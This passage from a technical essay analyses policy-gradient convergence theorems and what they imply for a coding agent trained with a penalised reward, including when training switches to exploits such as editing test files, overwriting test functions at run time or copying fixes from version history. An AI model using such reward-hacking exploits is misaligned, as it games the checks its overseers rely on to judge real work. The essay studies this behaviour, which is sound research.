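| Run-time overwriting fails as well | S, earning 0.60 | Y, earning 0 |

Before the changes, the table and the planner make the same choices. Yet the table contains no predictions or comparisons, and after the changes it keeps using a strategy that no longer works. So a policy can match the planner on the training tasks without planning or being able to get around a new block. The table is also less contrived than it may look, because the simplest convergence theorems concern policies with separate adjustable numbers for each state, and such a policy converges to a table of this kind.

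Even retraining may not improve the table quickly. If the table's choices are still somewhat random and it picks Y 99.9% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts has a 94% chance of containing only Y. In that case all 64 earn 0, so the task reward provides no learning signal for that group.

How designers block a strategy also matters. If they change only the penalty, a policy they have stopped training will behave as before, because reward affects it only through training updates. A planner that chooses actions by the reward function would respond immediately. A fair test of a trained policy therefore has to change the environment or describe the new rule in the policy's input text.

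Arbital cites human behaviour as evidence for the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. When the law forbids a profitable practice, people very often switch to a similar one that the wording just fails to cover. But people can read a new law and plan around it before anyone has punished them. The analogy therefore supports the prediction about planners but is little evidence about a policy that changes only through repeated updates.

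A policy can also get around a block without planning. For a language model, the state includes the output of earlier commands, so a lookup table can have a row for the case in which copying from the version history (Y) returns an error. If overwriting the test function (X′) earned a reward after that error in training, the row will contain X′. The policy would then switch from Y to X′ in the middle of a task, as a planner might, but only because it had memorised what to do after the error. To show that a policy can find new substitutes, researchers need to test it with a block unlike those it met in training.

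A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly distinguishes foresight from exploiting a flawed reward. A policy can exploit the flaw slightly by chance, after which training reinforces that behaviour, and the process repeats until the exploit is reliable. The policy does not need to foresee this result at any stage.

Large networks are unlikely to be pure lookup tables, because they meet too many different situations to store each one separately. *Physics of RL* gives a toy model in which more varied training environments make explicit reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over task-specific skills, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as they do. The post says its assumptions may be unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. *The behavioral selection model* also predicts that narrow habits will do worse in unfamiliar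 situations, but says it is highly plausible that training is uniform enough for a collection of them to suffice. For example, if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each could earn the maximum reward.

Each conclusion therefore needs its own test. Researchers can check behaviour on the training tasks by comparing the policy's choices with the known optimum. They can test whether the policy finds new substitutes by fixing its weights, closing an exploit in an unfamiliar way, and watching what it does next. Planning is harder to establish, since very different internal processes can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Evidence for it would have to come from the network's internal computations, or from the policy's written reasoning to the extent that this reasoning guides its actions.

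## What the convergence theorems prove

Step 2 of the convergence argument is that policy gradient methods approach the optimal policy for the penalised reward. Agarwal and colleagues first proved this for softmax policies that learn from gradients alone. The result is not obvious, because the expected return is not a concave function of the scores, so gradient ascent could in principle stall before reaching the best policy. Before their work, the standard guarantee was only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

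Their theorem concerns a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1. (Any bounded reward, including a penalised one, fits this range after rescaling.) The policy has a separate score θ(s,a) for every action in every state, and each rollout begins in a state drawn from a starting distribution μ. Each update adds η times the exact gradient of the expected return to the scores. If

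μ(s) > 0 for every state s, and η ≤ (1 − γ)³/8

then the policy's value converges to the optimal value in every state as the number of updates goes to infinity. Here γ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies a reward.

The proof first shows that, with steps this small, no update lowers the value of any state. The values are bounded, so they converge to a limit. Suppose that at this limit some action would still be better than what the policy does. The gradient goes to zero, so the probability of this action, which has a positive advantage, must also go to zero. That requires some of the scores to grow without bound. The hardest part of the proof derives a contradiction from this growth, so no such action exists and the limit is optimal.

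The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. An optimal policy typically takes one action with certainty. A softmax policy can do this only if the difference between its scores is infinite, so training approaches the optimum but never reaches it.

### Why the theorem needs its conditions

For a softmax policy with separate scores, the gradient is

∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

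where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. An action's score therefore changes slowly if the policy rarely reaches the state, rarely takes the action, or gains little from it.

The condition on μ keeps d(s) above zero. If training never visits a state, the gradient for all its scores is zero, and the policy there does not change. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the theorem needs this condition. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample in which every state leads only back to itself. If the starting distribution leaves out one of these states, training can settle on a policy that is not optimal there. They note that the question remains open for processes whose states are better connected.

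Separate scores can represent a policy as close as desired to the optimal one, and they let the policy improve in one state without directly changing its choices in another. A network with shared weights does not guarantee either property. With exact gradients, every action contributes to every update, including actions that a sampled batch would miss. The limit on η prevents updates from overshooting, and it is strict for long tasks, at about one eight-millionth when γ is 0.99.

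Even exact gradients can be useless in practice if reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of correct choices. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each and a reward only in the last state. In their example, training adjusts the action probabilities directly instead of through softmax scores. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for large enough H. For H = 1,000 that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy is still far from optimal. Someone monitoring the training could easily mistake such a point for convergence.

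### When a better strategy takes off

The factor π(a|s) explains the long flat stretch in the two-strategy example of the previous section. Suppose one strategy has nearly all the probability, and a better one has probability p and earns Δ more.

In that example Δ was 0.37, and each update raised the log-odds of Y by 0.74 · p(1 − p). For any Δ the rate is 2Δp(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

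While p is small, the last factor is close to 1, and 1/p falls at a constant rate of 2Δ. Starting from 1/p, it would reach zero after

t ≈ 1/(2Δp)

One unit of time is one update with a step size of 1, or eight updates with a step size of 1/8, the largest that the theorem allows for a one-step task. The formula gives these times in the coding example:

| Better strategy | Dominant strategy | Δ | p | Take-off time |
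|---|---|---|---|---|
| X′, run-time overwriting | S, honest work | 0.35 | 0.000999 | about 1,400 |
| Y, the unrelated exploit | S, honest work | 0.37 | 0.000001 | about 1.4 million |
| Y, the unrelated exploit | X′, run-time overwriting | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 25 million |

The last row assumes that Y still has its original probability when X′ takes over. By then, Y's advantage has fallen from 0.37 to 0.02 because the policy already earns 0.95 without Y.

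Dropping the factor (1 − p)² has little effect. With the factor included, the time for the better strategy to reach a probability of one half is very nearly (1/p + 2 ln(1/p) − 1)/(2Δ), which is about 18 units longer for X′ and 36 for Y. Treating separate updates as continuous change also has little effect, since each update is tiny. Leaving out every other strategy is the serious approximation.

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, proves a bound of the same form. From some starting policies, softmax policy gradient needs at least C/(Δp) time to leave a suboptimal strategy, where C is a positive constant. In the paper's experiment, one action earned slightly more than the others, which all earned the same. The escape time was inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

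The state factor d(s) matters when a strategy takes several unusual choices in a row. Suppose Y requires two commands, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and the agent falls back on honest work if it omits either. The policy rarely reaches the second choice, and the first is worth little because the second usually doesn't follow. The gradient at each choice is therefore about Δp, where p is the probability of the whole sequence. Both choices become more likely together, which halves the take-off time to about 680,000 units. With separate scores for each state, splitting a rare strategy into less rare steps speeds up take-off only in proportion to the number of steps.

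### Worse strategies lengthen the wait

In the four-strategy example, the first update after the penalty made X′ slightly less likely, because the score of honest work rose much faster. Honest work gained only because a worse strategy, editing the test file (X), pulled the average reward below 0.60.

X′ goes on declining for a long time. Solving the gradient equations for all four strategies gives roughly the following course:

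| Time | Probability of X | Probability of X′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80 | 1% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1,400 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 19,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 74,000 | below 1% | about one half |

When the simple formula predicts that X′ will take off, its probability is in fact a tenth of what it was. The switch comes about fifty times later than predicted. As X disappears, the share of X′ falls roughly as the square root of the share of X, and it recovers only once X has become almost as rare as X′. If X earns g less than the dominant strategy and starts out far more common than X′, the wait is about

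g · x / (6Δ²p²)

where x and p are the starting probabilities of X and X′, each divided by that of honest work. The wait now grows with the square of 1/p.

The policy then has to move from X′ to Y. Honest work is now the inferior strategy that helps keep the dominant one, X′, in place, and Y is only 0.02 better than X′. The same formula puts this second switch more than a trillion units away. Over any realistic duration, plain policy gradient therefore ends with X′, the nearest unblocked strategy, even though its theoretical limit is Y. In the previous section, a KL penalty had the same effect by changing the optimum. Here the optimum is still Y, but the policy ends with X′ because the base policy produced X′ more often than Y.

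Mei and colleagues observed a milder case in their 2020 paper, with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They started two runs with 94% probability on the worst action. When the best action had 5% and the second-best 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two percentages were swapped, the policy moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. For a policy that starts with the second-best action dominant, the take-off formula gives 1,250 updates at their step size of 0.4.

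*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes self-trapping near a policy that almost always takes one action. Every action worse than the dominant one raises the dominant action's score, while every better action lowers it. Two exploits that both earn more than honest work therefore help each other at first, because each pulls the average reward above what honest work earns, but they compete once one of them dominates.

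A moderately good strategy can also hold a policy back in more general settings. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study softmax policies in which related outputs can share features. They prove that outputs with mediocre reward can attract probability and stall training near them for an arbitrarily long time. Lowering the reward of such an output can then speed up the move to the best one. This suggests that designers who penalise the exploit X′ risk removing the strategy that was keeping the policy away from Y.

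The same paper shows that changing the reward of an improbable output has a negligible effect for some time, even with exact gradients. Its guarantee is very conservative. For Y, with a tolerance of one percentage point, it covers only about one unit of time, but Y stays negligible for more than a million units even in the faster, two-strategy calculation.

### From guaranteed convergence to exponential time

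Mei and colleagues turned the convergence theorem into a rate. For a task with one decision and a step size of 2/5, they show that the optimality gap after t updates is at most

5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They also prove that c cannot fall to zero during training. A matching lower bound shows that the gap eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t.

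The usefulness of this rate depends on c. If training begins with equal probabilities for all K actions, c is at least 1/K, and the gap with four strategies is below 0.01 after 8,000 updates. If the base policy gives Y one chance in a million, c is at most 0.000001, and the bound becomes 5 trillion divided by t. Since the gap in the example was never above about 0.43, the bound is uninformative for more than ten trillion updates. This is far too pessimistic in the two-strategy case, where Y's probability starts to rise quickly after about 3.4 million updates at that step size, but the second switch in the four-strategy case does take trillions of updates.

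For tasks with many states, the bound also grows with the number of states, with 1/(1 − γ)⁶, and with the mismatch between the states where training starts and those an optimal policy visits. If a language model's state is the whole text so far, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states of 1,000 tokens, and no conceivable amount of training would make the bound useful.

A worst-case result rules out a generally better bound for the plain method. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, include it in their survey. For any discount factor above 0.96 and a sufficiently large number of states |S|, some decision process exists on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

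(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates just to bring the gap down to 0.15, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the return. The construction needs only three actions and exact gradients. It was designed to be hard, though, and it does not establish that coding tasks resemble it. It does show that convergence in the limit is compatible with no useful progress in any feasible run, which leaves step 4 of the argument without support from step 2.

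### Methods that converge faster

Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a|s). It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's output probabilities. Directions that would barely change the policy get larger steps. With separate scores, the update becomes

θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + η · A(s,a)/(1 − γ)

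so a rare action gains as much as a common one with the same advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, from equal starting probabilities, the gap after T updates is at most log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T), where |A| is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear in it.

If training starts from a different policy, the log|A| in their proof is replaced by a term that, for a single decision, equals log(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the optimal action. This term is 13.8 for Y, compared with 1.4 for four equally likely strategies. A rarity that slows plain policy gradient by a factor of 250,000 or more therefore increases this term for natural policy gradient by a factor of about ten.

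In the four-strategy example with a step size of 1, X′ overtakes honest work after 20 updates, and Y overtakes X′ after about 345. Both exploits win in the order that plain policy gradient would produce, but within hundreds of updates instead of trillions. The designers' penalty, the rewards and the base policy are the same in both cases, so the choice of algorithm alone can decide whether a run ends in honest work or substitution. (These figures assume that the algorithm knows the advantage of every strategy, including those it has never sampled.)

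An entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability by adding τ times the entropy, the average of −log π(a|s), to the return. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy for this modified objective shrinks exponentially fast. That best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to exp(R′/τ). With τ at 0.04, Y would get 62% and X′ 38%. A KL penalty of the same strength gave Y only 0.1%, because it pulls the policy towards the base policy, whereas entropy pulls it towards equal probabilities.

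Exponential convergence can still start slowly, because π(a|s) still multiplies the entropy bonus in the gradient and the proven rate depends on the lowest probability of any action. In the two-strategy example, the bonus shortens Y's take-off time from 1.35 million units to about 570,000. Mei and colleagues also consider training with the entropy bonus first and removing it later, which restores the original optimum. Their bound on the length of the first phase grows with e^(1/τ), which is about 70 billion at τ = 0.04.

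Combining entropy with natural policy gradient avoids the problem at the start. Cen and Chi report that, from equal starting probabilities, the gap to the optimum of the modified objective shrinks by a constant factor per update, regardless of the number of states. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum for the original reward by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), which is 0.055 for one decision among four strategies with τ = 0.04.

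Agarwal and colleagues analyse a stronger term, the log barrier, which adds a multiple of the average log-probability of all actions. In a one-state task, its gradient for each action's score is λ(1/|A| − π(a|s)), where λ here is the barrier's strength. This gradient does not shrink when the action is rare. With λ = 0.01, Y's probability starts to rise quickly after about 950 units in the two-strategy example. The barrier gives a bound that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but it makes the policy keep using every action occasionally. Cen and Chi note that practitioners use it less than entropy.

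Mei and Osband modify the gradient by weighting each action's term by a function of the product of its advantage and −log π(a), so that rare successes count fully and rare failures count for little. In its extreme form, their method drops every action with a negative advantage, which in the coding example would remove the pull of X. It escaped much faster from the bad start where plain policy gradient was stuck for over 7,000 updates. They prove an escape time that is logarithmic in the ratio of the dominant action's probability to the best action's, provided the best action has at least 1/K of the probability outside the dominant one. At the start of the coding example that minimum would be 2.5%, so the guarantee covers neither exploit.

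### Which conditions language-model training breaks

Language-model training departs from the original theorem in several ways:

| Assumption of the theorem | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| A separate score for each action in each state | One network shares its weights across all texts |
| Exact gradients | Sampled rollouts give noisy estimates |
| Rollouts may start in any state | Rollouts start from a set of task descriptions |
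| A step size below a proven limit | Developers choose a learning rate by experiment |
| Updates along the gradient of expected return | Clipping and normalised advantages alter the update |

The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so training may still converge when an assumption is broken. Starting only from task descriptions may matter less than it seems, because a softmax policy gives every token some probability and can therefore reach every text that continues a training task. Mei and colleagues' counterexample relies on an unreachable state, so it does not apply here. But d(s) can be so small for most of these texts that their scores hardly change.

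Normalising advantages can even make take-off happen sooner. If GRPO used the exact mean and standard deviation of the rewards instead of a group's, and each strategy earned a fixed reward, the rewards would barely vary while a better strategy was rare. Dividing by their standard deviation would then magnify that strategy's advantage, and the take-off time would be about 1/√p, or only 1,000 units for Y. If honest work instead averaged 0.60 because individual attempts scored either 1 or 0, the standard deviation would be about 0.49 however rare Y was, so the division would only halve the take-off time. In either case, a group of 64 rollouts would almost never contain Y.

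A network with shared weights may be unable to represent the optimal policy, so training may be unable to converge to it. For this case, Agarwal and colleagues bound how far the learned policy's return can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. They use a version of natural policy gradient and scores that are linear in a set of features. The bound has three parts. One shrinks with more updates and another with more samples per update. The third depends on how badly the features predict returns in the states the comparison policy would visit, and further training does not reduce it. If the comparison policy uses Y, then for this third part to be small, the features have to predict well in situations that arise when an agent copies fixes from the version history, which the current policy may hardly ever enter.

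## Local optima and path dependence

Policy gradient training eventually approaches the best strategy if it has exact gradients and a separate score for each strategy. Real training has neither, and it can end with honest work (S) or run-time overwriting (X′) even though the unrelated exploit Y would earn more.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change in the weights can improve, although some very different policy earns more reward. For a softmax policy, such an optimum usually lies at infinitely large scores, so training keeps moving towards it without reaching it. An agent stuck at a local optimum with a reward of 0.60 would keep working honestly no matter how much compute its developers added.

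On a plateau the gradient is almost zero, but training eventually leaves it. The two-strategy run plateaued at honest work, and the four-strategy run's longest plateau was at X′. The reward curve is as flat at a local optimum as it is on a plateau.

Training is path-dependent if the policy it reaches depends on where it started or on chance events along the way. A planner that compares all its options reaches the same answer regardless of the order it considers them in. But two training runs with identical rewards and the same base policy can end with different strategies if only one of them happens to sample X′ early.

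### When early luck becomes permanent

With exact gradients, natural policy gradient moved the coding agent to X′ within 20 updates and to Y after about 345. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, show that this speed becomes a weakness once the algorithm has to learn from samples. In their setting, it draws one strategy per update and observes the reward without noise. It then divides the reward by the strategy's probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. The score of the drawn strategy a rises by

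η · r(a)/π(a)

where η is the step size, and the other scores stay the same. All rewards are positive, so a strategy gains whenever the algorithm draws it, even if it is a bad one.

Suppose the agent has only two strategies, honest work (S) and X′, that X′ starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and that η is 0.1. Each draw of S raises its score by about 0.06, which cuts the odds of X′ by about 6%. The chances of drawing X′, summed over all future updates, are then only 0.017. About 98.3% of runs never draw X′, however long they continue, and they stay with honest work. In the other 1.7%, the first draw of X′ raises its score by at least 95, and the probability of honest work falls to almost zero. The same would happen if X′ earned only 0.30, half as much as honest work, so chance largely decides which strategy the agent ends up with.

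Mei and colleagues measure this tendency with the committal rate. Imagine that the algorithm drew the same strategy a at every update. The committal rate of the algorithm on a is

κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : limsup t^α · [1 − π_t(a)] < ∞}

or roughly the largest power α for which the combined probability of all other strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best strategy only if κ is at most 1 for every inferior one.

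Two examples show why the limit is 1. If the other strategies' share at update t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of never drawing any of them is (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)…, which equals one half. If their share is 1/(t + 1), that chance is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…, which falls to zero, so the algorithm is certain to draw one of them eventually. Natural policy gradient without a baseline shrinks their share exponentially, so its committal rate is infinite.

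Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, because its updates shrink as one strategy takes over. Mei and colleagues prove that it still converges in probability to the best strategy, so the failure applies to the faster methods and not to policy gradients in general. A low rate doesn't guarantee convergence to the best strategy, because an algorithm that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

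The same paper proves a trade-off for algorithms that commit equally fast to good and bad strategies. Such an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the optimum, but only if the gap shrinks no faster than 1/t. Faster convergence brings some chance of ending at the wrong strategy. PPO grew out of natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues offer the trade-off as an explanation of why practitioners need to try several random seeds. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the analysed update is much simpler than PPO.

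The proposed remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best run, since the chance that every run fails falls exponentially with the number of runs. This works against designers who hoped for an honest agent. In the example with S and X′, keeping the highest-scoring of ten runs raises the chance of ending with X′ from 1.7% to 16%.

### What a baseline restores

Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. A value baseline V is the current policy's average reward, and with it the drawn strategy's score changes by η · (r(a) − V)/π(a). *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best strategy with probability one, and that the gap between the policy's average reward and the best strategy's reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

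The baseline has this effect because it shrinks the reward for repeating a strategy. Once honest work dominates, V is close to 0.60, so another honest draw is worth almost nothing above average. With the baseline, the committal rate falls from infinity to 1. Baselines are usually added to make estimates less noisy, but that cannot explain this result, because the variance of the natural gradient estimate grows without limit as a strategy's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline.

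In the example with S and X′, the baseline V lies slightly above 0.60, so each draw of the honest strategy S slightly lowers its score. The chance of drawing X′ never falls below one in a thousand, and at least 99% of runs draw it within about 4,600 updates. Without the baseline, only 1.7% of runs ever drew it. With the baseline, drawing an exploit worth 0.30 would lower that exploit's probability. The baseline therefore makes training much more like a planner's choice, which in this case means that the policy switches to the exploit more reliably.

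The proof requires separate scores for each state and action, and the true value of the current policy as the baseline. For tasks with many states, it also requires exact action values and a starting distribution that covers every state. If rewards are noisy, the step size has to shrink with the drawn strategy's probability and the size of its advantage, so setting it requires quantities that the algorithm would normally have to learn.

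That smaller step cancels the division by π(a), which had made rare strategies take over so abruptly. In the earlier example of S and Y, if Y has a probability of one in a million and sampled rewards lie between −1 and 1, each draw of Y raises its score by only about 0.017, and Y needs roughly 58 million updates to take off. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action earned about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, which happen to be the same rewards as for Y and X′. The policy started with 88% probability on the second-best action, and its reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best action.

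GRPO's group mean is also a baseline, but it is an estimate from a few rollouts. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* leaves estimated baselines as an open question, so its theorem does not directly apply to GRPO.

The level of the baseline matters too. Mei and colleagues consider a fixed baseline between the rewards of the best and second-best strategies, or between 0.95 and 0.97 for the coding agent. Drawing an inferior strategy then always makes that strategy less likely, and training is fast and certain to find the best strategy. If the baseline is above 0.97, every draw lowers the probability of the strategy drawn, and the policy never settles. To choose a baseline of 0.96, designers would already have to know that an exploit worth 0.97 existed.

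### Strategies that share weights

A neural network computes the scores of different strategies from shared weights. In the simplest model of this, each strategy a has a fixed list of features φ_a, and its score is φ_a · θ, the sum of the features multiplied by adjustable weights θ. Any change to the weights then moves several scores at once.

Suppose the coding agent has three strategies and two features:

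| Strategy | Irregular commands | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| S: honest work | 0 | 0.60 |
| X: editing the test file | 1 | 0.00 |
| Y: the unrelated exploit | 2 | 0.97 |

The rewards are linearly realisable, meaning that some weighting of the features reproduces them exactly. Here the second feature is the reward itself, so a policy with a large weight on it and none on the first would always choose Y.

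Let S start at about 90%, X at 10% and Y at one in a million. Almost all the gradient comes from the contrast between S and X, and it pushes the weights in the direction φ_S − φ_X = (−1, 0.60). The agent learns to avoid irregular commands and to favour reward. For each unit of this push, the log-odds of X against honest work fall by 1.36, and those of Y by 1.78, because Y uses twice as many irregular commands. Y therefore disappears even faster than X and never contributes enough to reverse the push. The policy converges to honest work, even with exact gradients and unlimited training.

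The outcome depends on the starting point and the features. If the base policy had used Y more than about 0.3 times as often as X, the same rewards and features would have led to Y. If Y needed only one irregular command, its log-odds would fall by 0.78 instead of 1.78, so it would outlast X and eventually become the dominant strategy.

In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen, using an example in which three actions earn 4, 2 and −2 and two features reproduce those rewards exactly. The proof settled a question that Agarwal and colleagues had left open. Mei, Dai and colleagues also cite an earlier result that there can be exponentially many inferior local maxima in the worst case.

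Another of their examples has four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, again with two features. In one arrangement, the region of weights where the policy almost always takes the action worth 8 borders the region for the action worth 9, and softmax policy gradient moves from the first region to the second. If the features of the actions worth 8 and 7 are swapped, the region for 8 instead lies between the regions for 7 and 6. Training from the same starting weights then stops at the action worth 8.

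The coding agent's strategies fit the same pattern, with Y corresponding to 9, X′ to 8, S to 7 and X to 6, because both neighbours of X′ earn less than it does. An agent at X′ would stay there, because every small change in its weights adds either honest work or test edits, and both reduce its reward.

A different algorithm might escape the local optimum. Natural policy gradient reached 9 in the arrangement where softmax policy gradient got stuck, but in a third arrangement it ended at 8 while softmax policy gradient succeeded. So whether training ends at Y depends on the algorithm as well as the network's features.

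### Conditions for reaching the best strategy

Mei and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for natural policy gradient with exact gradients to reach the best strategy from any starting point. When the features are fitted to the rewards by least squares, the best strategy must have the highest fitted value. The fit can be poor in every other respect.

For softmax policy gradient, they proposed two conditions. Some weighting of the features has to rank all the strategies in the right order, and each strategy's feature vector has to have a larger product with itself than with any other strategy's. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, report a counterexample, so these conditions are not enough. Their corrected version for three strategies keeps the ordering condition and adds

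(φ₂ − φ₃) · (φ₁ − φ₃) > 0

where strategy 1 is the best and strategy 3 the worst. When training moves probability from the worst strategy to the middle one, the same change in the weights must also help the best one against the worst. In the coding example the product is −1 + 0.582 = −0.418, so the condition fails. If Y needed only one irregular command, the product would be +0.582, and training would be certain to reach Y.

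With more strategies, the requirement applies to every i, j and k for which i earns more than both j and k. The product (φ_i − φ_j) · (φ_best − φ_k) must not be negative, and it must be positive if i is the best strategy or if j and k are the same. Separate scores satisfy this automatically. Under these conditions, Lin and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient reaches the best strategy with probability one, even with sampled actions and noisy rewards, and at any constant learning rate. A very large rate can still cause oscillations and long plateaus before it gets there.

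They also show that the approximation error, the distance between the rewards and the closest fit the features allow, does not predict whether training succeeds. Training can fail when this error is zero and succeed when it is larger than any possible difference in reward between two policies. Bounds that include an approximation error, such as Agarwal and colleagues' bound for natural policy gradient, can therefore be far too pessimistic for a given run.

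These results apply to a single decision with fixed features. A language model makes a long series of decisions and changes its own features as it learns, and Lin and colleagues leave both extensions to future work. Their conditions are also demanding because they constrain every triple of strategies, and a large network's features are unlikely to satisfy them for thousands of ways to pass a test. But the conditions are only sufficient, and in one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, training reached the best of six actions even though no weighting of the features could rank all six correctly.

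### Exploration bonuses

Developers often add a bonus for varied behaviour to help training get past local optima. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) distinguishes two effects of such a bonus, which changes both the shape of the objective and how often a sampled update points in a useful direction.

The effect on the objective is easiest to see in their example of a car in a valley with two floors. The car starts on the higher floor and earns more the lower it gets. Its policy has only two adjustable numbers, so Bolland and colleagues could map the whole objective. Without a bonus, the best policy has a return of 71.8, and a local optimum has a return of 62.2. They then added bonuses for visiting varied positions or for taking varied actions:

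| Bonus for variety in | Weight | Does a local optimum remain? | Return at the new global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.05 | Yes | 71.8 |
| Positions | 0.1 | No | 71.7 |
| Positions | 1 | No | 68.6 |
| Actions | 0.01 | Yes | 71.4 |
| Actions | 0.1 | Yes | 69.1 |
| Actions | 0.5 | No | 64.1 |

The position bonus removed the local optimum with almost no loss of return, while the action bonus had to be so strong that it reduced the return by more than 10%. Position bonuses are harder to compute, because they require an estimate of how often the policy visits each position. Bolland and colleagues also explain that no bonus can remove local optima and preserve the optimum in every environment, because a bonus that always preserved the optimum would have to leave the objective unchanged.

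In the three-strategy coding example, an entropy bonus keeps the policy from getting stuck at honest work (S), because the bonus rises very steeply as a strategy's probability increases from zero. The combined objective then has only one stationary point. With a bonus weight of 0.04, the policy at that point uses Y on 99.99% of tasks. A bonus that makes training more reliable can therefore also make an agent stop working honestly.

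### The policy that a KL penalty selects

A KL penalty also reshapes the objective. The optimum it produces, π* ∝ π₀ · exp(R′/β), has already appeared in the convergence argument, with π₀ standing for the base policy. It follows from the objective for a single choice among strategies:

Σ π(a) R′(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

To find the maximum, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R′(a)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this definition gives R′(a) = β log(Z · π*(a)/π₀(a)). Substituting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

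β log Z − β · D_KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. If each strategy has its own score, π* is also the only stationary point. Training then cannot get stuck in a local optimum, and in the limit the starting point matters only because the base policy appears in the formula.

The four-strategy example gives very different policies for different values of β:

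| β | Honest work S | Run-time overwriting X′ | Unrelated exploit Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 55% | 0.08% |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.005 | under 0.01% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.002 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

A planner that maximised R′ would choose Y in every row. The anchored policy weighs reward against familiarity, and the ratio of two strategies shows the exchange rate:

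π*(Y)/π*(X′) = (1/999) · exp(0.02/β)

At β = 0.05, Y would have to earn 0.35 more reward than X′ to make up for being 999 times rarer in the base policy. It earns only 0.02 more, so the policy uses exploit X′ more often than exploit Y until β falls below about 0.003.

The more likely exploit is not necessarily the one most similar to X. If the base policy had copied fixes from the version history more often than it overwrote test functions, the same formula would have favoured Y. To predict the substitute under a KL penalty, designers would learn more from the base policy's outputs than from a list of close variants of the forbidden strategy.

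Replacing the reference policy between rounds, as the iterative version of GRPO does, weakens the anchor. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after n rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(nR′/β), the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/n. With β = 0.05, Y overtakes X′ in the eighteenth round.

### Strategies that earn the same reward

As β approaches zero, Y gets nearly all the probability, even though it earns only 0.97 to X′'s 0.95. But if the two exploits earn exactly the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and X′ stays 999 times as likely as Y for every positive β. Such ties are probably common when the reward is pass or fail, since any exploit that always passes the tests earns the maximum.

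Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their setup, a policy first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer, and each strategy is either valid or invalid for a given task. As the KL term vanishes, the trained policy keeps the base policy's proportions among the strategies that remain after training. On an unfamiliar task, the strategies that remain are those that were valid on the most training tasks, with tasks more similar to the new one counting for more. These strategies need not be valid for the new task, so training can suppress every strategy that would have worked on it.

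Cheng and colleagues state that, without a KL term, the policy collapses to the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. Because the plain gradient contains the factor π(a), the more common of two equally good strategies gains probability faster, whereas a planner would have no reason to prefer either.

The proof assumes linear softmax policies with fixed features and training tasks with orthogonal features, although Cheng and colleagues say the analysis extends to linearly independent features. They also compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. On 240 questions with 16 responses each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used only one of them in all 16 responses.

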